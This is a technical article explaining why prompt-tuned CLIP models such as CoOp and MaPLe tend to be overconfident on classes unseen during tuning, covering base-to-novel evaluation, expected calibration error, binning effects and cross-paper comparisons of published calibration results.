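# Overconfidence of prompt-tuned CLIP models on classes not seen in tuning

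## CLIP, learned prompts and the confidence of a prediction

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model OpenAI released in 2021, classifies images by matching them to written class names. For example, someone sorting photographs of dogs can give it a list of breeds and get back a probability for each, without having to train it on dog photographs. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to one such task without changing its weights. It replaces the words around a class name ("a photo of a ...") with vectors learned from a few labelled images.

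*Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first described how a tuned model's confidence tends to exceed its accuracy on classes not used in tuning, while its confidence on the classes used in tuning is about right or too low.

### How CLIP scores an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors with the same number of dimensions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and to lower it between that image and the other texts in the batch. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two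 vectors after scaling each to length one. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Classification is the same matching exercise with class names in place of captions. The user writes each name into a template. Radford and colleagues recommend "A photo of a {label}." as a default, because the texts in CLIP's training data were seldom single words. The text encoder then produces one vector per class, the class's text feature. CLIP takes the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each text feature and multiplies it by a fixed scale of about 100, which gives the class's logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

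p(c | x) = exp(100 · cos(x, w_c)) / Σ_k exp(100 · cos(x, w_k))

Here x is the image's vector, w_c is the text feature of class c, and the sum runs over every class on the user's list. The prediction is the class with the highest probability. Untuned CLIP with a hand-written template is called zero-shot CLIP and is the usual baseline for tuned models.

The scale of 100 comes from pre-training. Radford and colleagues trained the scale along with the model's other parameters, starting from about 14, and capped it at 100 because higher values made training unstable. Prompt tuning normally keeps the final pre-training value, as Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022) do in *Prompt Distribution Learning*. Most papers write the rule with a temperature τ that divides the cosine, so τ = 0.01 means a scale of 100. Wang and colleagues instead use τ for the scale itself, which multiplies the cosine.

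Suppose the list has three names on it, and take two photographs of beagles. The cosines below are invented, but the arithmetic is CLIP's.

| Class name | Cosine, photo A | Probability, photo A | Cosine, photo B | Probability, photo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 0.28 | 70.5% | 0.30 | 94.6% |
| boxer | 0.27 | 25.9% | 0.27 | 4.7% |
| pug | 0.25 | 3.5% | 0.25 | 0.6% |

The cosine for "beagle" is higher than the cosine for "boxer" by 0.01 in photo A and by 0.03 in photo B. The ratio between two classes' probabilities is the exponential of 100 times the difference in their cosines, so "beagle" is 2.7 times as probable as "boxer" in photo A and 20 times as probable in photo B. Without the factor of 100, the three probabilities for photo A would be almost equal, at 33.8, 33.4 and 32.8 per cent.

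The probabilities depend only on the differences between cosines, so adding 0.05 to all three leaves them unchanged. The winning class's probability also depends on which other classes are on the list. If twenty more breeds are added, each with a cosine of 0.25, the probability of "beagle" for photo A drops from 70.5 to 41 per cent, although neither the photo nor the text feature for "beagle" has changed.

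### Learning the words around the name

CLIP's accuracy is sensitive to the wording of hand-written prompts. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, found that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy on Caltech101, a dataset of generic objects, by more than five points. To address this sensitivity, they introduced CoOp (Context Optimization), the first prompt learner for CLIP and the one that most others modify.

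Every word enters CLIP's text encoder as a vector of 512 numbers. CoOp keeps the vectors for the class name and replaces those for the surrounding words with M free vectors:

[v_1] [v_2] ... [v_M] [class name]

These vectors need not correspond to real words, and all classes share them. M was usually 16 in the original experiments. The same group later used four vectors, initialized with the embeddings of "a photo of a", for a total of 2,048 learned numbers.

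Training uses a handful of labelled images per class, called shots. For each image, the procedure computes the class probabilities by the rule above and then the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Each training step passes the gradient of this loss back through the frozen text encoder and slightly adjusts the shared vectors. The image encoder receives no prompt, so the image vectors don't change, and tuning can change a prediction only by moving the text features.

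Tuning can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss after a prediction is correct. Both photographs in the table are classified correctly, but the loss is 0.35 for photo A and 0.05 for photo B. Once a prompt classifies its training images correctly, tuning can lower the loss further only by raising the correct class's score relative to the others. Because the scale is fixed, this means widening the gap between the correct class's cosine similarity and those of the other classes.

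Three variants of CoOp recur in the calibration studies, and they differ in what they let the tuning change.

CoCoOp makes the prompt depend on the image. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, suspected that a fixed prompt overfits the classes it was learned on. They added a small two-layer network, the Meta-Net, which takes the image's vector and outputs another vector that is added to each of the shared prompt vectors. Every image therefore gets its own set of text features. This makes CoCoOp slower than CoOp, because the text encoder has to run again for each image. The paper on KgCoOp, the third variant, reports training times of 160 milliseconds per image for CoCoOp and 6 for CoOp.

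MaPLe (Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) puts learnable vectors into both encoders. The standard configuration adds two to each of the first nine layers of each encoder. A learned linear map computes the image-side vectors from the text-side ones, which ties the two encoders together during training. Both the image features and the text features of a MaPLe model therefore differ from those of zero-shot CLIP, so an explanation of its confidence based only on the text side is incomplete.

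KgCoOp keeps CoOp's prompt and adds a leash. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, had noticed that CoOp lost more accuracy on unseen classes in datasets where its text features had moved further from the hand-written ones. Their training loss is

L = L_ce + λ · (1/N) Σ_i ‖w_i − w_i^clip‖²

where L_ce is the cross-entropy, w_i is the learned text feature of class i, w_i^clip is the text feature from the hand-written prompt, and N is the number of classes in the tuning set. They set λ to 8. With λ at zero the method is CoOp again, which makes KgCoOp convenient for experiments: turning one dial moves the model from free tuning towards zero-shot CLIP. The penalty covers only the classes in the tuning set. It restrains the features of other classes indirectly, through the vectors that all of them share.

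Five more prompt learners appear in the results. ProDA and ProGrad work only on the text side. ProDA (Lu and colleagues) learns a collection of prompts and models the resulting text features as a Gaussian distribution. ProGrad (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2022, *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*) discards the part of each update that conflicts with zero-shot CLIP's predictions. The other three change both encoders. PromptSRC (Khattak, Wasim and colleagues, 2023, *Self-regulating Prompts*) keeps features and outputs close to those of frozen CLIP and averages the prompts over training. MMRL (Guo and Gu, 2025, *MMRL*) feeds tokens from one shared learned space into the upper layers of both encoders. HiCroPL (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Hierarchical Cross-modal Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*) uses text prompts to refine image prompts in the early layers, and image prompts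 to refine text prompts in the later ones.

### From base classes to novel ones

An ordinary image classifier learns one weight vector per class from pictures of that class, so it cannot recognize a class without training pictures. CLIP computes its weight vectors from class names, and this also works with a learned prompt. To apply a CoOp prompt to a new class, the user keeps the learned vectors and replaces the old class name with the new one. The text encoder then produces a text feature for the new class, and CLIP scores images against it as before.

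Zhou and colleagues introduced an experiment to test this in the CoCoOp paper. It divides a dataset's classes into two halves. The model is tuned on labelled images of the first half, called the base classes. It is given the names and images of the other half, called the novel classes (or "new" in some papers), only at test time. In a dataset of scenes, "cathedral" and "arrival gate" may be base classes and "wind farm" a novel one.

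There is reason to hope the swap will work, because one set of vectors has to serve every base class. It ought to pick up what those classes have in common, such as being photographs of scenes, and that should suit "wind farm" as well. Zhou and colleagues also built a version of CoOp that learns a separate set of vectors for each class. It can do better on some fine-grained tasks, but a set learned for "cathedral" doesn't show what to put around "wind farm", so they left this version out of their later tests on unseen classes.

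Sharing the context vectors across classes makes it possible to swap in new class names, but the vectors may not suit those names. Plain CoOp training uses only base names, and because the text encoder is a deep non-linear network, a prompt change that moves the embedding of "cathedral" helpfully may move that of "wind farm" in quite a different direction. Zhou and colleagues found that CoOp's learned context distinguished base scenes well but did much worse on novel ones.

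MMRL scores base and novel classes differently. For base classes, it averages two sets of probabilities, one computed from the image encoder's usual output vector and one from its added tokens. For novel classes, it uses only the usual output, which Guo and Gu say retains more of CLIP's general knowledge. A difference in MMRL's confidence between base and novel classes therefore reflects the change in scoring rule as well as the change in classes.

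### When confidence matches accuracy

The confidence of a prediction is the probability that the softmax assigns to the winning class, which is 70.5 per cent for photo A and 94.6 per cent for photo B. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. If only 65 are correct, the model is overconfident, and if 92 are correct, it is underconfident. These terms apply to groups of predictions, because a single prediction is simply right or wrong. A model can be overconfident on one group and underconfident on another.

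Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gets 55 per cent of its images right and reports 55 per cent confidence each time is a poor classifier but perfectly calibrated. Confidence can also change while every answer stays the same. Halving CLIP's scale to 50, for example, lowers the confidence for photo A from 70.5 to 55 per cent but leaves "beagle" in first place. So if tuning makes a model overconfident, its accuracy may have fallen, its confidence may have risen, or both.

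*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared many image classifiers on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes. It found zero-shot CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, even though CLIP was the only model in the comparison not trained on ImageNet's labels. A result on one dataset does not guarantee good calibration on satellite images or textures, but it does mean that a large calibration error after tuning is a change that needs explaining.

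Whether tuning makes a model overconfident or underconfident depends on the prompt learner as well as on the classes. The 2024 paper described tuned models in general as overconfident on novel classes and underconfident on base classes. In tests by Wang, Li and Wei (2025), reported in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, CoOp was overconfident on novel classes and about right on base classes, while KgCoOp was underconfident on base classes and about right on novel ones.

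Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence when a person or a program uses confidence to decide which answers to accept. Guo and colleagues give the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. Suppose a clinic sends every answer with confidence below 90 per cent to a doctor and accepts the rest. If the model is calibrated, at most about 10 of every 100 accepted answers are wrong. If the model is overconfident and only 70 of every 100 are right, 30 errors go unreviewed. An underconfident model would instead send the doctor some answers that didn't need review. The clinic may well miss overconfidence if it tests the tuned model on its own labelled images, because those images come from the base classes, where the model's confidence is accurate or too low.

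## Running the test and measuring the error

Researchers test a tuned model's calibration on novel classes by running the base-to-novel experiment from the CoCoOp paper and comparing the model's confidence on the novel images with its accuracy. They summarize the comparison with two measures, both in percentage points. The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so it is positive when the model is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the images into bins by confidence and averages the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Most papers report only ECE, which doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

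### Splitting the classes and tuning

After halving the list of classes, the tester tunes the prompt on 16 labelled images of each base class. Wang and colleagues did this in 2024 on 11 datasets already standard in papers on prompt learners, and later calibration studies mostly use the same datasets. The last column of the table gives the ECE that Wang and colleagues measured for zero-shot CLIP on the novel classes.

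| Dataset | Images of | Base classes | Novel test images | Zero-shot ECE, novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | general objects | 500 | 25,000 | 2.09 |
| Caltech101 | general objects | 50 | 916 | 1.60 |
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 19 | 1,788 | 3.42 |
| StanfordCars | car models | 98 | 4,039 | 3.31 |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 51 | 1,410 | 4.91 |
| Food101 | dishes | 51 | 15,000 | 1.83 |
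| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | 50 | 1,667 | 6.55 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 199 | 9,900 | 3.48 |
| DTD | textures | 24 | 828 | 6.86 |
| EuroSAT | land, from satellites | 5 | 3,900 | 9.12 |
| UCF101 | human actions | 51 | 1,849 | 5.52 |

When the number of classes is odd, as with DTD's 47 textures, the base half gets the extra one.

Most papers report an unweighted average over the datasets as their main result, so EuroSAT, with five novel classes, counts as much as ImageNet, with 500. It also helps to check which datasets went into the average. *M-PFT* (2026), which proposes a new tuning method, describes its averages as covering 10 fine-grained datasets, but its zero-shot ECE of 4.43 is the average of all 11 figures in the table. Leaving out ImageNet, the obvious one to exclude, would give 4.66.

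Tuning results also depend on chance, for example on which 16 images of a class end up in the training set. Wang and colleagues tuned each model three times and averaged the results, but three runs are few for datasets where results vary a lot. *DeCoOp* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports CoOp's accuracy over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on OxfordPets and 5.1 points on EuroSAT. Published averages for CoOp's ECE on novel classes also vary, from 12.63 in *M-PFT* to 13.84 in the 2024 paper and 14.58 in the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues. A one-point difference between methods from different papers is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

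A tester who also wants to fit a correction needs separate images to fit it on. Wang and colleagues set aside another four images per class on most datasets. They took these from the base classes, because a real user has no labelled images of novel classes.

### Choosing which names compete

In the standard test, the model chooses a name for each novel image from the novel names only. For a novel scene from SUN397, it has 198 possible answers, and the 199 base names are excluded. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenworldAUC* that this assumes somebody has already sorted the images into base and novel. A user who wants to classify scenes will more often have one list of all 397 names.

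Adding the base names can lower accuracy on novel images but can't raise it, because the correct name must outscore more names. Confidence can rise or fall. Suppose a photograph of a wind farm has a cosine of 0.28 with "wind farm" and 0.26 with "windmill", and no other novel name comes close. CLIP then answers "wind farm" with 88 per cent confidence. If the base name "field" is added with a cosine of 0.27, the answer stays correct and its confidence drops to 67 per cent. If "field" has a cosine of 0.32 instead, CLIP wrongly answers "field" with 98 per cent confidence. A tuned prompt that raises the scores of base names on images of novel classes would produce confident errors like this one, and the standard test can't detect them.

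Zhou and colleagues ran the version with all names on the list, called open-world prompt tuning, on the 11 datasets. Zero-shot CLIP classified 65.5 per cent of the novel images correctly, compared with about 74 per cent in the standard test. CoOp classified 57.7 per cent correctly. The researchers also measured how well each model separates base images from novel ones, using the highest probability among the base names as the score. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random base image scores higher than a random novel image, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Zero-shot CLIP reached 80.7 per cent and CoOp 75.8 per cent, so tuning on the base classes had made the model worse at recognizing that an image did not belong to them.

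One remedy in the same paper uses zero-shot CLIP to decide whether an image belongs to the base or novel half of the classes. CoOp then classifies the images assigned to the base half, and zero-shot CLIP classifies the rest. This raised accuracy on novel images to 68.2 per cent. But the main results in both open-world papers are accuracies and detection scores, which don't show whether the signed gap on novel classes grows or shrinks when base names are also candidate labels.

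The open-world test has a complication of its own, which is that a single score for all images depends on how many of them are novel. Hua and colleagues write overall accuracy as

overall accuracy = P_b · A_b + P_n · A_n

where P_b and P_n are the shares of base and novel images in the test set, and A_b and A_n are the accuracies on each with all names competing. CoOp's overall accuracy in the DeCoOp experiments was 65.6 per cent. If half the images were novel, its accuracy on base images was about 73 per cent. The same model would then score about 71 per cent on a test set with five base images for every novel one, and about 60 per cent with the proportions reversed. A signed gap computed on the mixed set shifts in the same way. Even when all names compete, it is better to compute the figures for base and novel images separately.

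A tester who wants to compare a model with published calibration results should use only the novel class names, because the published tests do. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model should also test it with the list of class names its users will have.

### Running zero-shot CLIP on the same images

Calibration error on novel classes is evidence about tuning only if zero-shot CLIP is better calibrated on the same images. Papers on prompt tuning usually assume this and cite the ImageNet comparison by Minderer and colleagues. For instance, Wang and colleagues (2025) described zero-shot calibration on StanfordCars as almost perfect.

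Other researchers disagree. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) concluded that CLIP is "generally miscalibrated" without any tuning, across a variety of prompts and datasets. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared CLIP models with different training sets and found that they are not consistently better calibrated than other classifiers. Their calibration depended most on which images and texts they had learned from, and how many.

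Part of the disagreement comes from testing different models. According to *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), the good calibration that Minderer and colleagues found comes mainly from models trained on WIT, OpenAI's dataset for the original CLIP. LeVine and colleagues show results for a model of the same size trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset. The prompt-tuning studies use OpenAI's models, so Minderer and colleagues' finding is more relevant to them.

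The favourable finding came from ImageNet, and it still doesn't carry over to every dataset. In the table above, zero-shot ECE is 2.09 on ImageNet but 6.86 on DTD and 9.12 on EuroSAT, where "well calibrated" overstates how closely confidence matches accuracy.

The wording of the hand-written prompt also affects ECE. *C-TPT* (2024), a study of prompt tuning on single test images, compared 80 hand-written templates and found that templates with similar accuracy could have quite different ECE. A tester could therefore make a tuned model look better or worse by choosing another template for the baseline. The two papers by Wang and colleagues report the same average ECE for zero-shot CLIP on base classes (3.58) but different averages on novel classes (4.43 in 2024 and 4.61 in 2025). Zero-shot CLIP involves no tuning, so the difference must come from the evaluation or the reporting.

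None of this casts doubt on the largest effects. On DTD, CoOp has an ECE of 26.86, compared with the 6.86 that Wang and colleagues report for zero-shot CLIP. It does matter for small effects, because an ECE of 5 on novel classes might be an improvement for EuroSAT and a clear deterioration for Food101. The baseline should use the same images, class names and bins as the tuned model, and the tester should also report the baseline's signed gap. If zero-shot CLIP is underconfident by 4 points and the tuned model is overconfident by 4, their ECEs may be identical even though tuning has moved the gap by 8 points.

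Recent work still treats zero-shot CLIP as the standard that tuned models should return to. For example, *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a training loss term meant to preserve the structure of CLIP's original features, on the grounds that this structure is well calibrated.

### Computing ECE and the signed gap

To compute ECE, the tester sorts the N test images into bins by confidence. Bin k contains n_k images, with mean confidence conf_k and accuracy acc_k. Then

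ECE = Σ_k (n_k / N) · |acc_k − conf_k|

Here is an invented example with 100 images in three bins.

| Confidence | Images | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 60% | 20 | 50% | 12 | 60% | −10 |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 15 | 50% | +20 |
| above 80% | 50 | 90% | 41 | 82% | +8 |

The ECE is 0.2 · 10 + 0.3 · 20 + 0.5 · 8 = 12 points. The signed gap keeps each bin's sign, so it is −2 + 6 + 4 = +8 points. The tester can also get it without bins by subtracting accuracy over all 100 images (68 per cent) from mean confidence (76 per cent).

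If the confidences stay the same but the model gets 8, 27 and 49 images right in the three bins, the differences become +10, −20 and −8. The ECE is still 12, but accuracy is 84 per cent and the signed gap is −8. The model is now underconfident instead of overconfident, yet a paper that reports only ECE would give both cases the same score. Wang and colleagues mark signed values as ECE* in some of their figures, but their main tables give plain ECE.

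The size of the signed gap can never exceed ECE. The signed gap is the weighted sum of the bin differences and ECE is the weighted sum of their absolute values, so

|Σ_k (n_k / N) · (conf_k − acc_k)| ≤ Σ_k (n_k / N) · |conf_k − acc_k|

The two sides are equal when no two bins have differences of opposite sign. If a paper reports mean confidence and accuracy, the size of the difference between them is a minimum for ECE, however the bins are chosen. If it reports only ECE, the average overconfidence could be anything up to that value, including zero or a negative number.

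### How the bins and the number of images affect ECE

Merging bins can only lower ECE or leave it unchanged. If the tester in the first example merges the lower two bins, the merged bin has 50 images with a mean confidence of 62 per cent and an accuracy of 54 per cent. The errors of −10 and +20 partly cancel, so ECE drops from 12 to 8. With a single bin, ECE is the size of the signed gap.

Using more bins has the opposite problem, because each then holds fewer images and its accuracy depends more on luck. A perfectly calibrated model would still get an ECE above zero, since absolute values turn every chance deviation into an error. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. In a bin of n images with true accuracy p, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and its average distance from p is about 0.8 times that. If the confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over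 K equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about

0.31 · √(K / N)

With ten bins, this is 3.4 points for the 828 novel images of DTD and 0.6 for the 25,000 novel images of ImageNet. With 100 bins, the DTD figure rises to around 10 points. The confidences of a real model are not spread so evenly, and the figure is lower when most of them are close to 1. Still, the different sizes of the two test sets probably explain part of the gap between zero-shot CLIP's 6.86 on DTD and its 2.09 on ImageNet.

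Chance inflates a small ECE much more than a large one. When confidence in a bin is 30 points too high, random deviations in accuracy mostly cancel in the average, because the difference stays positive either way. CoOp's ECE of 26.86 on DTD is therefore hardly affected, but the difference between two methods with ECEs of 4 and 5 on DTD may be mostly noise. Averaging over three tuning runs doesn't remove the inflation, because all three values contain it.

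A tester can estimate the effect for a particular model by simulation. For each image, the program randomly draws "right" or "wrong", with the probability of "right" equal to the model's confidence, and then computes ECE from these draws. Repeating this a few hundred times shows the ECE a calibrated model with the same confidences would get. The signed gap doesn't have this problem, because chance is as likely to lower it as to raise it. The standard error of accuracy on 828 images is at most 1.7 points.

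Studies also differ in the number of bins they use. Wang and colleagues show ten in their breakdown of DTD, whereas Minderer and colleagues used 100, with an equal number of images in each. ECE values from such different set-ups are not comparable, particularly on small test sets.

### ACE, MCE and PIECE

Wang and colleagues report three further metrics in both papers. These are the 2024 averages for novel classes.

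| Prompt learner | ECE | ACE | MCE | PIECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 13.84 | 13.76 | 3.80 | 14.71 |
| MaPLe | 5.77 | 5.71 | 1.82 | 7.59 |
| KgCoOp | 4.36 | 4.43 | 1.18 | 6.67 |

Adaptive calibration error (ACE) sets the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of images. With bins of equal width, if a model is nearly always confident, most images fall into the top bin and the others are almost empty. In these results ACE is within 0.1 points of ECE, so the placement of the edges made little difference.

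Maximum calibration error (MCE) is normally the largest difference between confidence and accuracy in any bin. It is meant for uses where the worst case matters more than the average. The published values can't be MCE in this sense, because the largest difference can't be smaller than the weighted average of the differences (ECE), and CoOp's MCE of 3.80 is far below its ECE of 13.84. The 2025 paper has the same problem, with an MCE of 3.72 and an ECE of 14.58. The code may multiply each bin's difference by the bin's share of the images before taking the largest, which would explain the low values.

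Proximity-informed ECE (PIECE) groups images by both confidence and proximity, which measures how close an image's features are to those of other images. Unusual images have low proximity. At the same confidence level, a model may be overconfident on unusual images and underconfident on typical ones. These errors can cancel within a bin in ECE, but PIECE includes both. PIECE is higher than ECE for all three learners, by 0.9 points for CoOp and 2.3 for KgCoOp. Some of that increase may be real error that ECE missed. But PIECE also splits the test set into smaller groups, which raises the result by chance, as described above, and the effect is largest for models with little error.

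### Reading the bins

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The model is overconfident in bins below the diagonal and underconfident in bins above it. Unlike a single number, the diagram shows at which confidence levels the model is miscalibrated. It should include the number of images in each bin, because a large error in a bin of five images is weak evidence of miscalibration.

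Wang and colleagues give the same information as numbers for the novel classes of DTD. Each entry is confidence minus accuracy. The bin labels appear to be upper limits, so "0.9" covers confidences from 0.8 to 0.9. The last column adds the resulting range for CoOp's accuracy in each bin.

| Bin | CoOp | MaPLe | ProGrad | CoOp's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
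| 0.2 | +19.24 | 0.00 | −3.82 | 0–1 |
| 0.3 | +18.86 | −12.80 | +0.14 | 1–11 |
| 0.4 | +15.87 | +3.90 | −0.10 | 14–24 |
| 0.5 | +20.42 | +16.73 | +4.29 | 20–30 |
| 0.6 | +33.28 | +10.50 | +6.31 | 17–27 |
| 0.7 | +30.30 | +38.07 | +3.48 | 30–40 |
| 0.8 | +37.84 | +23.93 | +8.11 | 32–42 |
| 0.9 | +41.60 | +19.11 | +1.23 | 38–48 |
| 1.0 | +18.57 | +12.13 | +4.86 | 71–81 |

The entries of exactly zero are probably empty bins. CoOp is overconfident in every other bin, so by the inequality above, its signed gap equals its ECE. This means its mean confidence on novel textures is about 27 points higher than its accuracy. MaPLe has one underconfident bin, so its signed gap is a little smaller than its ECE of 15.71.

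In the bin labelled 0.9, which holds answers with a confidence of 80 to 90 per cent, CoOp's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 41.6 points, so fewer than half of those answers are right. Chance can't explain a gap this large, because even if the bin held only 20 images, the standard error of its accuracy would be about 11 points.

Suppose a program, like the clinic described earlier, accepts CoOp's answers above a threshold of 80 per cent and sends the others to a person. Of every 100 answers it accepts, 52 to 62 are wrong in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 and 19 to 29 in the bin above it, whereas a calibrated model would get at most 20 wrong. The overall error rate is between those two ranges and depends on how many images fall into each bin, which the published table doesn't include. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent lowers the error rate to between 19 and 29 per cent, but that is still about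 two to three times the 10 per cent maximum for a calibrated model.

Between confidences of 0.6 and 0.9, CoOp's accuracy rises only from 30–40 per cent in the lowest of the three bins to 38–48 per cent in the highest. Raising the threshold within this range would send many more answers to a person without making the accepted ones much more reliable. ProGrad's confidence, by contrast, is within about 8 points of its accuracy in every bin, so a threshold roughly indicates how accurate answers at that confidence are.

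Someone who knows the program's confidence threshold can skip the bins and count how many answers on images from novel classes have confidence above it, and how many of those are wrong.

### Reporting base and novel classes separately

A complete report gives the number of test images, accuracy, mean confidence, and ECE (with the number of bins) on each half of the classes, for both the tuned model and zero-shot CLIP. Many papers condense this into one number per method. For accuracy, they usually use the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), where a and b are the base and novel accuracies. It is closer to the lower of the two, so it penalizes a method that does poorly on one half.

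Wang and colleagues (2025) say they focus mainly on the "harmonic mean" column for ECE, but the numbers in it are arithmetic means. For example, CoOp has an ECE of 3.07 on base classes and 14.58 on novel ones. The column gives 8.82, which is the arithmetic mean up to rounding, while the harmonic mean would be 5.07. The same is true of their accuracy table, which gives a mean of 72.36 per cent for accuracies of 82.97 and 61.74 per cent, although their harmonic mean is 70.80.

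For calibration error, the mislabelled column of arithmetic means is the better choice. A harmonic mean gives more weight to the smaller number, which for errors is the better result. KgCoOp has an ECE of 5.82 on base classes and 4.48 on novel ones, for a harmonic mean of 5.06. CoOp would tie with it on that measure, although CoOp's error on novel classes is more than three times as large. The arithmetic means, 8.82 for CoOp and 5.15 for KgCoOp, do show a difference.

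A single average over base and novel classes can mislead. If a model is underconfident by 5 points on base classes and overconfident by 5 on novel ones, its average signed gap is zero even though it is miscalibrated on both. Averaging ECE avoids this cancellation but doesn't show which classes the error is on. Two other prompt learners in the 2025 paper, CoPrompt and TCP, have nearly the same average ECE, 4.26 and 4.39. But CoPrompt's ECE is 2.56 on base classes and 5.96 on novel ones, while TCP's is 4.71 and 4.07. Despite its slightly higher average, TCP has the lower calibration error for a user whose images come mostly from novel classes.

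## Results for each prompt learner on base and novel classes

Four studies report the average calibration of tuned CLIP models, covering thirteen prompt learners. CoOp has a large calibration error on novel classes in all four studies, as does DePT in the one study that includes it. CoCoOp, MaPLe and CoPrompt are somewhat worse calibrated on novel classes than zero-shot CLIP, while seven others are about as well calibrated as zero-shot CLIP or slightly better. The results for ProDA conflict. The general claim from 2024 that tuned models are overconfident on novel classes and underconfident on base classes therefore needs to be checked separately for each learner.

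### Average ECE in four studies

All four studies use the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and tune it on 16 images per base class. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four learners not introduced earlier. DePT trains an extra classification head on the base classes alongside the prompt. TCP feeds each class's text feature into its prompt. CoPrompt penalizes differences between the tuned model's outputs and those of frozen CLIP. PromptKD trains its prompts so that the model imitates a larger tuned CLIP model.

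Each cell below gives the average ECE on base classes, then on novel classes. Averages marked with a dagger cover ten datasets, without ImageNet, and the others cover all eleven.

| Model | Wang and colleagues (2024) | Wang and colleagues (2025) | *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) | *M-PFT* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.58 / 4.43 | 3.58 / 4.61 | 3.58 / 4.43 | 3.79† / 4.65† |
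| CoOp | 2.95 / 13.84 | 3.07 / 14.58 | 6.35 / 12.45 | 6.82† / 12.63† |
| CoCoOp | 3.71 / 6.29 | 3.60 / 6.14 | 4.52† / 5.55† | 4.52† / 5.55† |
| MaPLe | 2.76 / 5.77 | 2.75 / 5.46 | 3.19† / 5.76 | 3.29† / 6.18† |
| KgCoOp | 5.83 / 4.36 | 5.82 / 4.48 | 6.02 / 3.71 | 6.37† / 3.90† |
| ProDA | 5.11 / 4.27 | – | 4.02† / 9.03† | 4.02† / 9.03† |
| ProGrad | 5.76 / 4.22 | – | 5.15† / 4.52† | 5.15† / 4.52† |
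| PromptSRC | 3.76 / 3.84 | 3.75 / 4.15 | 4.26† / 4.57† | 4.26† / 4.57† |
| DePT | – | 6.04 / 14.58 | – | – |
| TCP | – | 4.71 / 4.07 | – | – |
| CoPrompt | – | 2.56 / 5.96 | – | – |
| PromptKD | – | 4.73 / 4.38 | – | – |
| HiCroPL | – | – | – | 3.81† / 3.69† |
| MMRL | – | – | – | 2.66† / 3.72† |

The right baseline for a figure with a dagger is zero-shot CLIP on the same ten datasets, which has an ECE of 3.79 on base classes and 4.65 on novel ones. Both 2026 papers also quote zero-shot CLIP's eleven-dataset figure of 4.43 beside ten-dataset results. ProGrad and PromptSRC, with novel-class ECEs of 4.52 and 4.57, look slightly worse than zero-shot CLIP against that figure but are slightly better than the ten-dataset baseline of 4.65.

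Not all columns in the table are independent measurements, because Wang and colleagues built their 2025 experiments on the 2024 code. Their zero-shot averages on novel classes differ between the two years only because ECE on DTD is 6.86 in 2024 and 8.89 in 2025.

The two 2026 papers share a senior author and, apparently, most of their baseline results. For six of the seven learners that both include, the averages in *M-PFT* exactly match the earlier paper's averages with ImageNet left out, and MaPLe's differ by no more than 0.1. *M-PFT* therefore adds new evidence on CLIP only for HiCroPL and MMRL. Some values in the earlier 2026 paper also match the 2024 values to two decimals, including CoOp's ECE on both halves of ImageNet. In effect, two groups have measured the common learners, one of them twice and the other once.

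Wang and colleagues ran the same code again for the five learners that appear in both of their papers. Between the two papers, base-class averages differ by at most 0.12 points and novel-class averages by at most 0.31, except for CoOp's novel-class average, which differs by 0.74. The real uncertainty may be larger, since the two sets of runs could share random seeds and therefore training images. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two learners is weak evidence of which is better calibrated.

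### CoOp and DePT

CoOp's average ECE on novel classes is between 12.45 and 14.58, roughly three times that of zero-shot CLIP. In the 2024 results, CoOp has a higher ECE than zero-shot CLIP on all eleven datasets except OxfordPets.

DePT's average ECE on novel classes is 14.58, the same as CoOp's in that study. The match is a coincidence, since the values for individual datasets differ. DePT's extra head was trained to recognize base classes and has no weights for novel ones, so it can't score them or reduce overconfidence on them. On base classes, DePT is worse than CoOp, with an ECE of 6.04 compared with 3.07.

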